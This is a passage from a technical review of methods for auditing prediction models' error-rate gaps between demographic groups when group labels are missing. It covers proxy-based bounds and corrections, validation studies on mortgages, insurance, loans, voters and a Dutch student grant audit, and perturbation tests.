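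This range includes the gaps of 5 and 15 points from the two earlier explanations for these districts. It also includes zero, so the auditor cannot tell which group the model serves worse. The extremes are possible, but they would require a strange pattern of errors. For a gap of 48 points, the model would have to miss every group B responder in North and no group A responder in South.

### Bounds when only users' groups are known

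The calculation above assumes that the auditor knows how many responders in each district belong to each group. A census gives, at best, each group's share of all users. Kallus and colleagues derive bounds for this harder case. For people with proxy value $z$, they start from

$$\max\bigl(0,\ P(B\mid z)+P(\text{missed}\mid z)-1\bigr)\ \le\ P(B,\text{missed}\mid z)\ \le\ \min\bigl(P(B\mid z),\ P(\text{missed}\mid z)\bigr),$$

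where "missed" means that the person responds and the model does not flag them. The same limits apply to flagged responders. Group B's highest possible false negative rate combines the largest possible number of missed responders with the smallest possible number of flagged ones. Kallus and colleagues prove that one group's highest rate and the other's lowest can occur together, so no method could narrow the range without further information.

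For the invented districts, these bounds allow any gap from −100 to 100 points. North has 200 users from group B, so all 48 of its missed responders could belong to B and all 132 of its flagged responders to A. If the same is true in South, the gap is 100 points. Swapping the groups gives −100 points. The range is this wide whenever each group has more members in every area than the area has missed responders or flagged responders. That is nearly always true of a model that predicts clicks at a rate of 1%.

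The bounds are more useful for common outcomes and for measures that do not depend on what people would have done. Kallus and colleagues tested them on mortgage approval rates, using 14,903 American applications from 2011 and 2012 with the applicants' recorded race hidden. They used county, income, or both as proxies because the public data contain no surnames. Every range contained the true racial gap in approval rates, but all the ranges were wide and included zero, and adding income to county barely helped.

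Their second test had better proxies, including genetic variants related to both race and the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Few companies have a proxy as informative as a genetic test. Patients need very different doses of warfarin, and a simple model predicted which of 4,891 patients needed a high dose. With the genetic variants as the proxy, the bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model correctly recommended one less often for Asian patients than for the others. Adding current medications to the proxy also showed that this rate was higher for Black patients than for all other patients combined. The direction of the gap between White and Black patients stayed unclear with every proxy.

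Kallus and colleagues also tried a smoothness assumption, which is that the relationship between group and outcome is similar for people with similar proxy values, such as similar incomes. This narrowed the mortgage range based on income, suggesting that lenders approved White applicants at a higher rate than Black applicants, or at about the same rate. The two datasets cannot confirm the assumption, although they can sometimes show that a very strict version is false.

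### When a proxy is good enough

Stronger assumptions reduce the range to a single figure. Kallus and colleagues show that every error-rate gap is identifiable if, among people with the same proxy values, group membership is unrelated to both behaviour and the model's decision. This extends the weighted estimator's assumption to behaviour, and they consider it unrealistic for proxies as simple as surname and area.

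Awasthi and colleagues rely on a different condition. Among responders from the same group, the proxy's mistakes must be unrelated to the model's mistakes. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by

$$\gamma=\frac{|1-g_A-g_B|}{\left(\frac{s_B}{s_A}(1-g_B)+g_A\right)\left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}(1-g_A)+g_B\right)},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' shares of responders, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the shares of each group's responders that the proxy mislabels. This factor is never above 1, so under the condition a measured gap can understate the true gap but cannot exaggerate it. An auditor who knows the proxy's error rates can divide by $\gamma$ to correct the estimate.

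In the simple case of the invented districts, a proxy that labels everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B mislabels 20% of each group's responders. Group A makes up two-thirds of responders, so $\gamma$ is 0.556, the same divisor as in the comparison of districts. The correction also fails in the same way if the model misses people in South more often, whatever their group, because the proxy's mistakes are then related to the model's.

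Awasthi and colleagues tested the correction on 2,883 English and German footballers from a video game. One model predicted high wages from age and playing ability, and another inferred nationality from names. The condition was plausible because names should have little to do with age or ability among players of the same nationality and wage level. The true gap averaged 14 points, and the uncorrected estimate was off by an average of 8.3 points. With 100 players whose nationality was known, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, whereas an estimate based on those 100 players alone was off by 8.4.

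The correction did worse on a standard dataset of American adults, in which the models predicted high income and sex from largely the same inputs. The condition clearly failed there, and the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate. A lender's model is probably closer to this case, because income, address and spending are related to both race and the model's predictions.

*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) gives a similar warning after hiding race in 30,162 records from the same dataset. For the racial comparison that the data could estimate best, the disparity was 0.034 with the proxy and 0.028 with the recorded labels. The paper still calls the exercise cautionary, because an off-the-shelf race proxy may be poorly calibrated and its inputs may be directly related to income.

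Proxies are easier to justify when they replace something other than the group. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) considers a recommender whose auditor knows the groups but wants to compare them only on high-quality items, and has to estimate quality with another model. Suppose at least a share $1-p$ of the items labelled high-quality in each group really are high-quality. If the recommender's decisions are unrelated to the quality label once true quality and group are known, the measured gap is wrong by at most $2p$. Even if 90% of these labels are right in each group, the measured gap could be off by 20 percentage points, more than the invented lender's whole gap. Prost and colleagues find that some errors cancel out under further conditions, but note that the sources of error are harder to separate when group membership is uncertain.

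### Limits based on the proxy's error rate

An auditor may know how often a proxy is wrong without knowing whom it gets wrong. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, turn that error rate into a limit on the true gap. In the simplest case, the proxy wrongly labels the same share $u$ of all users as A and as B. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of all users who respond and carry each label, then

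$$|\text{true gap}|\ \le\ |\text{measured gap}|+u\left(\frac{1}{r_A}+\frac{1}{r_B}\right).$$

Even when a proxy is 99% accurate, its errors can be enough to double the measured gap or eliminate it. Suppose the proxy for the invented lender's 2,000 users wrongly labels 10 people as A and 10 as B. Among responders, the model misses 50 of the 200 labelled A and 40 of the 100 labelled B, a measured gap of 15 points. In the worst case, the 10 people wrongly labelled B are all flagged responders and the 10 wrongly labelled A are all missed responders. Correcting the labels then gives false negative rates of 20% for A and 50% for B, a gap of 30 points. If instead the 10 wrongly labelled B are all missed responders and the 10 wrongly labelled A are all flagged responders, both corrected rates are 30% and the gap is zero.

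The formula requires a condition that the auditor can check, unlike the independence conditions above. For each label, the number of people who carry it wrongly must not exceed either the number of flagged responders with that label or the number of missed responders with it. If errors are split equally, the invented proxy can be wrong about at most 4% of users, and at 4% the limit on the gap is already 75 points. A proxy based on names and addresses is unlikely to be that accurate.

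A company can also use the theorem to decide how to adjust its model. Bharti and colleagues prove that equalising error rates between the groups the proxy assigns gives the smallest worst-case gap only if the proxy makes equally many mistakes in each direction. Otherwise, leaving a calculated difference in error rates between those groups gives a smaller worst-case gap.

### Limits on calibration errors

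Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, extend the approach to calibration. Let $h$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let $\hat h$ be the proxy's guess, and let $e$ be the share of people it gets wrong. For a model $f$, the true multiaccuracy violation, $|\mathbb{E}[h(f-Y)]|$, satisfies

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[h(f-Y)]\bigr|\ \le\ \bigl|\mathbb{E}[\hat h(f-Y)]\bigr|+\min\bigl(e,\ \sqrt{e\cdot\text{MSE}}\bigr),$$

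where MSE is the model's mean squared error. The first term on the right is the violation measured on the proxy group. The second covers the people the proxy mislabels. Each of them can change the result by at most 1, which gives the limit $e$. If the model is accurate, its errors about them cannot all be large, which gives the square root. The same added term applies to multicalibration, which also requires the predictions to be right at each score.

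The auditor can calculate everything on the right without group labels for the company's users, as long as whoever built the proxy reports its error rate. The auditor does not have to assume that the proxy's mistakes are random.

Bharti and colleagues tested the limits on two Californian survey datasets and on 127,118 chest X-rays. In each test they removed a protected attribute, trained proxies for it, and calculated the largest possible multicalibration violation in any group. They then recalibrated the model on the proxy groups and calculated the limit again.

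| Prediction | Hidden attribute | Examples of proxy error | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | Black women 2.7%, White women 12.2% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | Black women 0.5%, all women 7.9% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | All women 2.7%, White patients 9.2% | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These figures are for decision trees, which started out poorly calibrated. Two better models for the X-rays had limits of 0.11 and 0.12 before recalibration. Their violations on the proxy groups were only about 0.03, so most of each limit came from the proxy's errors. Recalibrating the models made almost no difference because it cannot correct those errors.

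The limits are also weaker for small groups than they look. The violation is averaged over the whole population, but only the group's members contribute to it, so a group that makes up 5% of people cannot have a violation above 0.05, however wrong its predictions are. A limit of 0.13 therefore guarantees nothing about such a group.

Rare events cause a more serious problem. Consider an invented click model with a click rate of 1% and a proxy that is wrong about 15% of users. If the model does little better than predicting 1% for everyone, its mean squared error is about 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the added term is

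$$\sqrt{0.15\times 0.0099}\approx 0.039.$$

If the model's average prediction is right, predictions and clicks both average 0.01 per user. No group's multiaccuracy violation can then exceed 0.01, and no multicalibration violation can exceed 0.02. The bound is at least 0.039, which is larger than any possible violation, so it rules nothing out.

The auditor would need a much more accurate proxy to make the bound useful. Suppose a group makes up half of all users and clicks 1% of the time, and the auditor wants to rule out that the model predicts 1.2% for it. That error is a violation of 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, so the proxy would have to be right about more than 99.9% of users. The method can give a useful guarantee for predictions of income or illness, but not for most advertising models.

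### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is a finer proxy. Suppose surnames and smaller areas let the auditor sort the invented lender's 300 responders into two purer segments. The first has 192 responders from group A and 5 from group B, and the model misses 50 of the 197. The second has 8 from group A and 95 from group B, and the model misses 40 of the 103. The method of bounds now gives a false negative rate of 32% to 45% for group B and 22.5% to 29% for group A, with a gap of 3 to 22.5 points. The auditor has shown, without assuming anything about behaviour, that the model's false negative rate is higher for group B, at least among these users. The auditor still needs to know the groups' shares among responders, and will rarely find segments this pure outside highly segregated places.

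If the segments still contain both groups, an assumption about the direction of a difference can help. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) use the signs of two covariances. The first is positive if, on average, group B's responders are missed more often than group A's within the same district. The second is positive if responders from the same group are missed more often in districts where group B makes up a larger share of responders.

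In the invented districts, the gap is at least 5 points (the weighted estimate) if the first covariance is positive, and at most 15 points (the estimate from Goodman's regression) if the second is positive. If both are positive, the range shrinks from between −42 and +48 points to between 5 and 15. The auditor can get the same range by assuming only that the two covariances have the same sign.

This range holds only if the assumption is right. If the signs differ, the gap lies outside it, either between 15 and 48 points or between −42 and 5. The signs could differ if the model is less accurate for group B everywhere but has poorer data on mostly-A districts.

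Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 vaccination in 3,115 American counties. They expected Republicans to be less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and they expected local rules and social norms to reinforce the difference. About a million health records linked to voter registration supported both expectations. The resulting range for the gap between the parties excluded zero and was about 67% narrower than the range from the method of bounds. The linked records were too unrepresentative of the country to measure the gap directly, but they were adequate for checking its direction. An auditor could likewise use a small or unrepresentative set of group labels to check the direction of a gap.

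*Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* narrows the bounds by assuming that each group's rate changes linearly with an area's composition. The paper tested this on 8,430 datasets with known true values. According to PoliSciData, 88% of the real datasets met a rule for when to apply the method. In those, the bounds were about 44% narrower on average and still contained the true value about 99% of the time. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the errors of prediction models follow the same pattern.

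Even a small random sample of responders with known groups may be more useful than a better proxy. If the invented lender learned the groups of 100 randomly chosen responders, it could estimate the gap directly, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way. That range of about 40 points is still imprecise, but it is less than half as wide as the 90-point range from the districts. Collecting more labels would narrow it further, whereas adding unlabelled users would not narrow the bounds from the districts.

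The auditor can also choose whom to ask. Awasthi and colleagues repeatedly looked up the true group of the responders the proxy was least sure about and kept the proxy's guesses for the rest. In their test on American adults, this needed far fewer labels than choosing people at random, and it did not require the proxy's mistakes to be unrelated to the model's. Refusals can still distort the result, as in any voluntary survey.

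## Studies that checked proxy estimates against known labels

Bounds are often too wide to act on, so auditors usually rely on a single estimate from a proxy. Researchers test such estimates on data that records people's race. They hide the race labels, use the proxy to estimate the gap between groups, and compare the result with the true gap. The estimates usually get the direction of the gap right, but are often wrong about its size by about a third. Few of these tests measure a prediction model's errors, and none of the main ones involves clicks or purchases.

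### Mortgage approvals

Chen and colleagues ran the largest test, on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data leave out names, so they used the racial mix of adults in each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Thresholding overstated the gap in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated it.

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and worsened the overstatement. The Black and Hispanic applicants who kept a label lived in tracts where nearly everyone belonged to their group, and lenders approved them less often than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere. A low cut-off is not safe either, because its smaller error came from two opposing errors that partly cancelled, and they may not do so in other data.

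For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction and weighting was almost right. Chen and colleagues point out that this group tends to live in mixed areas and has a much smaller economic gap with White applicants. The same proxy and method can therefore produce different kinds of error for different groups in a single dataset.

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* tests a remedy on 1.46 million mortgage records from five eastern states. Weighting by census tract gave especially poor estimates for Black and Hispanic applicants. The remedy uses the lender's decision as a clue to race, along with income and loan amount, since a refused applicant in these data is more likely to be Black. If $\bar p_1(a)$ and $\bar p_0(a)$ are the average inferred probabilities of belonging to group $a$ among approved and refused applicants,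 and $\nu$ is the share of all applicants approved, the group's estimated approval rate is

$$\hat\mu(a)=\frac{\nu\,\bar p_1(a)}{\nu\,\bar p_1(a)+(1-\nu)\,\bar p_0(a)}.$$

This method is exact if the two averages match the group's true shares of approved and refused applicants. In the test, its estimates were much closer to the recorded approval rates than those from ordinary weighting. A related method estimated the racial make-up of political parties almost exactly among about 200,000 North Carolina voters.

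However, both methods needed training data from people whose race was on record, who made up 70% of the mortgage records and half of the voters. An auditor with that many labels could compare the groups directly. According to the paper, a small amount of labelled data would also help, which is plausible, but these experiments do not test it.

### Insurance prices

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to car insurance prices. It assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same sex and age group in the same zip code. The proxy used first name, surname and zip code to classify each voter by their most likely race.

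Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' using recorded race and $3.42 higher using inferred race, so the proxy overstated the gap by 29%. It slightly understated the gap for Hispanic voters, at $3.32 instead of $3.55. An auditor with only inferred race would therefore have wrongly identified Black voters, rather than Hispanic voters, as the group with the largest gap.

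Two effects pushed the estimate for Black voters in opposite directions. Wrong labels mix the groups together, which by itself would have reduced the estimated gap to $1.71. But the proxy's errors also depended on where people lived. White voters it labelled Black tended to live in zip codes with many Black residents, where premiums were higher, and Black voters it labelled White tended to live in zip codes with lower premiums. This second effect was larger, so the proxy overestimated the gap.

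Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment brought the estimates for Asian and Hispanic voters close to the true values, but the estimated gap for Black voters was still 31% too large. The prices in this test depend only on zip code, age and sex. A model that also uses other personal data could treat neighbours of different races differently, and this test cannot show how well the proxy would detect those differences.

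### Pandemic loans and Uber rides

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods of estimating race on 267,212 loans whose borrowers had all stated their race. The loans came from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to small American businesses during the pandemic. The outcome was whether a borrower got the loan from a fintech lender.

BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names, overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40%. NamePrism, a classifier that uses only names, understated it by about 30%. BISG, BIFSG and a machine-learning method called ZRP all reversed the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and BIFSG also reversed the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. Six of the seven methods assigned each person to the most likely group, so these results provide little evidence about weighting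 each person by the probability of belonging to each group.

The seventh was the surname method of McCartan and colleagues, which estimates racial gaps in outcomes from differences in outcomes between surnames. Its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. They were less accurate for gaps involving Asian borrowers, probably because country of origin affects both a person's surname and their business.

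A method's accuracy at classifying individuals did not reliably predict its accuracy at estimating gaps between groups. NamePrism was the worst method at identifying Black borrowers and put their share at 3%, when it was 24%. Yet it gave the best estimates of the gaps between Black and Hispanic borrowers and between Black and Asian borrowers, presumably by luck. This is a real example of a mismatch that Awasthi and colleagues proved can occur in theory.

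*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reported more encouraging results for Uber users who had stated their race and agreed to share it for research. Inferred race reliably showed the direction of disparities but not their size. Of these datasets, this one most resembles what an ordinary consumer app holds, but its users had volunteered and may differ from those who did not.

### Models that predict who votes

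Elzayn and colleagues ran the most relevant test for behavioural prediction models, because they measured error rates. They trained models to predict whether registered voters in six southern states would vote in 2016. In each state, they took 150,000 voters, hid the race of all but 1,500, and inferred it from names and addresses. They then compared the models' error rates for Black voters with those for everyone else.

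The method calculates both the weighted estimate and the slope of a line fitted to the model's errors against the inferred probability of being Black. The true gap lies between these two estimates if the two covariances from the previous section have the same sign, and the 1,500 labels are used to check this condition. Allowing for sampling error, the range between them contained the true gap in every test, for false positive rates, true positive rates and the share flagged. The range almost always showed the direction of the gap.

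The ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which ran from about −50 to +50 percentage points. This suggests the ranges were still around 25 points wide. The comparison also favours the newer method, because that of Kallus and colleagues uses no labels, and 1,500 labels are informative even without a proxy. In an invented example, 300 of the 1,500 people are Black, half of each group votes, and the model misses about a quarter of the voters. The labels alone would give the gap in false negative rates to within about 8 points either way, without inferring anyone's race. Combining labels with a proxy is more useful when the labelled people are not a random sample, as in the tax study described below.

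### Direction, ranking and size

The table gathers these results, with two tests from earlier sections.

| Study | People | Proxy | Gap measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17 million mortgage applicants | Census tract | Approval rate, White and Black or Hispanic | Too large with thresholding, too small with weighting |
| *Observing Context* | 1.46 million mortgage records | Census tract, weighted | Approval rate by race | Worst for Black and Hispanic applicants |
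| *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* | 1.85 million voters | Names and zip code | Monthly premium, Black and White | True gap $2.66, estimate $3.42 |
| Same | Same | Same | Monthly premium, Hispanic and White | True gap $3.55, estimate $3.32 |
| Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez | 267,212 business borrowers | BIFSG | Use of fintech lenders, Hispanic and White | Over 40% too large |
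| Same | Same | NamePrism | Same | About 30% too small |
| Same | Same | BISG, BIFSG or ZRP | Use of fintech lenders, Hispanic and Asian | Wrong direction |
| Rieke and colleagues | Consenting Uber users | Several methods | Various outcomes by race | Right direction, unreliable size |
| Elzayn and colleagues | Voters in six states | Names and address, with 1,500 labels | Error rates, Black and other voters | Range contained the true gap |
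| Kuriwaki and McCartan | 5.1 million voters | Racial mix of area | Share of Democrats, Black and White | True gap 54 points, estimate 72 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | 2,883 footballers | Names | True positive rate, English and German | True gap 14 points, estimate off by 8 |

The direction of a gap is the most reliable part of a proxy estimate, at least when one of the groups is White. All the reversals that Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez describe were between two minority groups. An estimate with the correct direction in these datasets may still have the wrong direction in another, and the invented app and website example showed that a proxy estimate can show a large gap where none exists.

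Group rankings based on inferred race are less dependable. They put the wrong group first in the insurance study, and the reversals in the loan data also put minority groups in the wrong order. An auditor deciding which group's complaints to investigate first should not rely on these rankings.

Proxy estimates are least reliable for the size of a gap between groups. Errors of 30% or 40% are common, and the estimates can be too high or too low, so an auditor cannot correct them with a standard adjustment. A regulator who sets compensation according to an estimated gap could easily order far too much or too little.

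Most of these tests also compared prices or approvals. Only the voting and football tests measured error rates, so there is little evidence on the figures that matter most for a click model.

### Who gets the wrong label

In the insurance study, the proxy put 81% of voters in the right group, but its accuracy varied widely between groups. The paper's counts imply that the proxy correctly labelled 91% of White voters, 79% of Hispanic voters, 65% of Black voters and 57% of Asian voters. It labelled almost a third of Black voters as White. The paper reports an accuracy of 74% for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black, so it does not measure how many Black voters the proxy missed.

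In the loan data, too, every method overcounted White borrowers and undercounted Black ones. Surnames are relatively weak evidence of whether an American is Black, and addresses are stronger evidence because of segregation. Black people in mostly White areas are therefore the hardest to identify. For Hispanic and Asian people, surnames are more informative than addresses.

Adding information to a proxy can make its estimates less accurate for some groups. In the loan data, surnames alone identified Hispanic and Asian borrowers better than surnames combined with first names and addresses. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) likewise find that adding inputs can affect accuracy differently for majority and minority groups.

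Proxies are least accurate for people outside the main categories. The insurance study's proxy correctly labelled only 13% of voters in its "other" category. In a study of health records, *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), BIFSG had an AUC of 34% for patients in "other" groups, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why a proxy that works in one place can fail in another

One reason is arithmetic. Suppose a proxy correctly labels 65% of group B and wrongly labels 7% of group A as B, roughly the rates for Black and White voters in North Carolina. Suppose also that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the model's, and that the true gap in false negative rates between the groups is 15 percentage points.

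| Invented example | B is 25% of responders | B is 5% of responders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people labelled B who belong to B | 76% | 33% |
| Estimated gap | 9.7 points | 4.6 points |

The proxy is equally good at recognising members of each group in both locations. But where group B is small, most of the people it labels B belong to A, so the two labelled groups look much more alike. An auditor who checked the proxy in the first location and applied the same correction in the second would get the wrong answer. Likewise, Wastvedt and colleagues' correction for clinical models relies on figures for how often the proxy is wrong, and those figures have to be right for the patients in the audit.

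The relationship between names and outcomes can also differ between populations, which is probably why McCartan and colleagues' surname method worked well among North Carolina voters but often did worse than simpler methods for Asian borrowers in the loan data.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of places. Only six American states, all in the South, record voters' race, and many tests use North Carolina's file. Some proxies also use name lists drawn from these same voter files, so tests on the files overstate those proxies' accuracy. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez chose loan data partly for this reason.

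*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that bias is probably the main source of error with BISG. Adding more people to the audit does not reduce this bias, so a very large audit can produce a precise estimate that is still inaccurate.

### Tax audits and matched records

Auditors can sometimes get true labels for part of their population by matching it to another dataset. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) used BISG to infer it in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They also matched some taxpayers to voter files that record race.

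One study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it selects people for audit without knowing their race. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* reports that the 2023 version of the study put the difference at 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the IRS audited about 1.2% to 1.6% of Black taxpayers and 0.3% to 0.4% of other taxpayers.

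The study uses the same two estimates as the voting test, and the matched records serve to check the signs of the two covariances.

Registered voters are not typical taxpayers, so the result still assumes that the signs are the same among taxpayers without a match. Nobody knows the true national gap, so the study applies the method but does not validate it. It also measures who gets audited, not how often the IRS audits people who have done nothing wrong.

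### Asking people

A company can also ask a sample of its users for their protected attributes. Elzayn and colleagues report that Meta has done this with the polling company YouGov. But the example in the first section showed that relying on voluntary answers can even reverse the measured gap between groups.

How much this matters depends on who stays silent. Let $m$ be a group's true false negative rate and $\hat m$ the rate among people who answer the survey. If $r_{\text{missed}}$ and $r_{\text{flagged}}$ are the shares of missed and flagged responders in the group who answer, then

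$$\frac{\hat m}{1-\hat m}=\frac{m}{1-m}\times\frac{r_{\text{missed}}}{r_{\text{flagged}}}.$$

In the invented lender's data, the false negative rates are 25% in group A and 40% in group B. If missed customers in both groups are half as likely as flagged ones to answer, the survey estimates are 14% and 25%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 11, but the estimate is still higher for group B. The order would reverse only if the response rate of missed customers, relative to flagged ones, were less than half as high in group B as in group A. For example, this would happen if missed and flagged customers answered equally often in A, but missed customers in B answered less than half as often as flagged ones.

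The lender can partly check this by comparing response rates between the invited people it had flagged and those it had not, and it can give more weight to whichever set responded less. But it cannot tell whether the difference in response rates was larger in one group than in another. Short follow-up interviews with people who ignored the first invitation could help, if enough of them agree to take part.

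Response bias also affects the validation studies. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez could test their proxies only on borrowers who had stated their race, and they cite evidence that willingness to state it is related to economic outcomes. A proxy may perform differently for borrowers who left the question blank, who are the people whose race it is meant to estimate.

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* examines health records in which some patients' race is recorded only after a delay. Analyses run before the labels were complete gave inaccurate estimates of disparities between groups, and the size and direction of the errors varied between comparisons. Filling in the missing race labels with BIFSG did not reliably correct these errors.

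### The Dutch student grant audit

A statistics office can supply labels without asking anyone. Dutch students who live away from their parents can claim a grant, and the Education Executive Agency (DUO) sent inspectors to check whether claimants lived where they said. An algorithm gave each student a risk score to help choose whom to check.

The algorithm did not use migration background as an input, but it gave higher scores to students who lived close to their parents. According to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*, official data indicated that students with a migration background tended to live near their parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that students in vocational education were also more likely to get a high score.

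Journalists first reported that DUO investigated students with a migration background strikingly often, and the consultancy PwC confirmed it. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that these findings relied on surnames and assessments because nobody had hard figures. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then gave Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on the use of algorithms, aggregate figures on the migration background of more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022.

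*DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* found bias against students with a non-European migration background in both the risk profile and the checking process as a whole. Erasmus Magazine reports that inspectors visited these students more often even when their risk was low, so the scores cannot explain the whole disparity. Ad Valvas describes the outcome as slightly worse than expected. The estimate based on surnames was therefore right about the direction of the bias and, if anything, understated the disparity.

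This design avoids both guesswork and response bias, and DUO did not need to learn any student's background. A lender could do the same by sending the office one list of missed responders and one of flagged responders. The office would return only the number of people from each group on each list. For the invented lender, those numbers would be 50 and 40 missed, and 150 and 60 flagged, which give the exact false negative rates.

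However, the office must hold the right categories, and the law must allow it to link them to a company's records. This would be difficult for race in the United States, where census data are confidential, and in France, where the census does not collect it. Linked labels also do not supply missing outcomes. DUO does not know which of the students it never visited were breaking the rules, so even complete data on migration background cannot show how many rule-breakers it missed in each group.

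## Tests that change an input and compare predictions

An auditor who can run a company's model can test how it responds to an input without group labels or outcomes. In a perturbation test, the auditor changes the district in a user's record and checks whether the predicted probability changes. This can reveal which inputs the model relies on, but it cannot show whether the new prediction is more accurate than the old one, because the test uses no information about what people go on to do. A model whose predictions don't change with district may still miss far more willing customers in one group than in another, and this gap may be larger than in a model whose predictions change a lot.

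### Changing one input, several inputs or the person's group

The simplest test changes a single input, such as the postcode, the hour or the phone model, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. It shows whether that input affects the prediction.

A bundle test changes several related inputs together. Someone who moves across a city gets a new postcode, and usually also a different distance to the nearest branch and perhaps a different internet provider. Changing all these inputs at once produces a record that a real person could have. But if the prediction changes, the auditor cannot tell which inputs caused it.

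In a counterfactual test, the auditor estimates what a person's data would have been if the person had belonged to another group. If a woman had been born a man, for example, she might have had a different job, income and shopping habits. Company records don't contain this information, so the auditor needs a theory of how group membership affects each input.

### How to run a test

An auditor without group labels can run single-input and bundle tests as follows:

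1. Draw a random sample of real users or visits from recent traffic. If a share $p$ of decisions change among $r$ users, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$. When 5% of decisions change, about 1,800 users give a margin of one percentage point.
2. Choose a change of realistic size. Moving an order from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. is reasonable if similar customers order at both times. For a bundle, find a real user in the other district with a similar purchase history and copy all of that user's location data.
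3. Run the original and the changed record through the same version of the model.
4. Record the change in the predicted probability and whether the decision changes. Count changes in each direction separately, because gains and losses cancel out in an average. In an advertising auction, rerun the recorded auction with the new prediction.
5. Repeat the test with innocuous inputs. If changing the postcode alters 4% of decisions and changing the last digit of the account number alters 3%, the model is unstable in general, and the first figure is weak evidence that postcodes matter.

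The share of changed decisions also depends on how many people score close to the cut-off. A tiny change in probability can alter many decisions in one segment and none in another, so the auditor should report both the change in probability and the share of changed decisions.

### Why a sensitive model can make fairer errors

The invented lender's district-only model flags everyone in the north, where most of group A lives, and nobody in the south, where most of group B lives. Suppose everyone in the north has a new phone, everyone in the south has an old one, and the lender trains a second model on phone age alone. The second model also flags only people in the north.

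| Invented example | District model | Phone model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change with the district | 100% | 0% |
| Decisions that change with the phone | 0% | 100% |
| Decisions that change with both | 100% | 100% |
| False negative rate, group A | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate, group B | 90% | 90% |

An auditor who changes only the district will find no effect in the phone model, although it misses 90% of group B's willing customers. The two models give every real user the same prediction. They differ only for combinations that nobody has, such as a northern address and an old phone, and a single-input test creates these records. The bundle test gives the same result for both models only if the auditor includes the phone.

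The opposite can also happen. In another invented example, 800 of 1,000 group A users live in North and 800 of 1,000 group B users live in South. People in South mostly deal with the lender by telephone, so they open its app less often than equally interested people in North. Within each district, the two groups behave alike.

| Invented example | Users in North | Responders in North | Users in South | Responders in South |
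|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often open the app | 400 | 180 | 200 | 80 |
| Sometimes open it | 300 | 15 | 400 | 80 |
| Rarely open it | 300 | 5 | 400 | 40 |

A model that uses only how often people open the app predicts a response rate of 13.6% for occasional users (95 responders among 700). With a cut-off of 15%, it flags only frequent users. A model that also uses the district predicts 5% for occasional users in North and 20% for those in South, so it also flags occasional users in South.

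| Invented example | Without district | With district |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change with the district | 0% | 35% |
| False negative rate, group A | 20% | 12% |
| False negative rate, group B | 50% | 18% |
| Gap | 30 points | 6 points |

The second model's predictions change with the district because app use understates interest in South. If the lender removed the district after seeing the 35%, the model would miss half of group B's willing customers instead of 18%. Including the district also raises the false positive rate, from 17.5% to 49.5% in group B and from 25% to 33% in group A. The extra false positives would be more serious if the model predicted fraud.

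A perturbation test is therefore a poor way to find out whether an error-rate gap exists. It is more useful for investigating a gap the auditor has already found by other means, or for checking a company's claim that its model does not use location.

### Themis and impossible people

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, automated single-input tests in a program called Themis. It measures the share of possible inputs for which changing a chosen characteristic changes the decision. If $K$ is the set of all possible inputs, $h$ is the model's decision and $\chi$ is the characteristic, the causal discrimination score is

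$$\frac{\bigl|\{k\in K:\ h(k')\ne h(k)\ \text{for some } k'\in K \text{ that differs from } k \text{ only in } \chi\}\bigr|}{|K|}.$$

Because checking every input would take too long, Themis generates inputs at random until the margin of error is small enough. The auditor can also choose several characteristics and let Themis change any of them.

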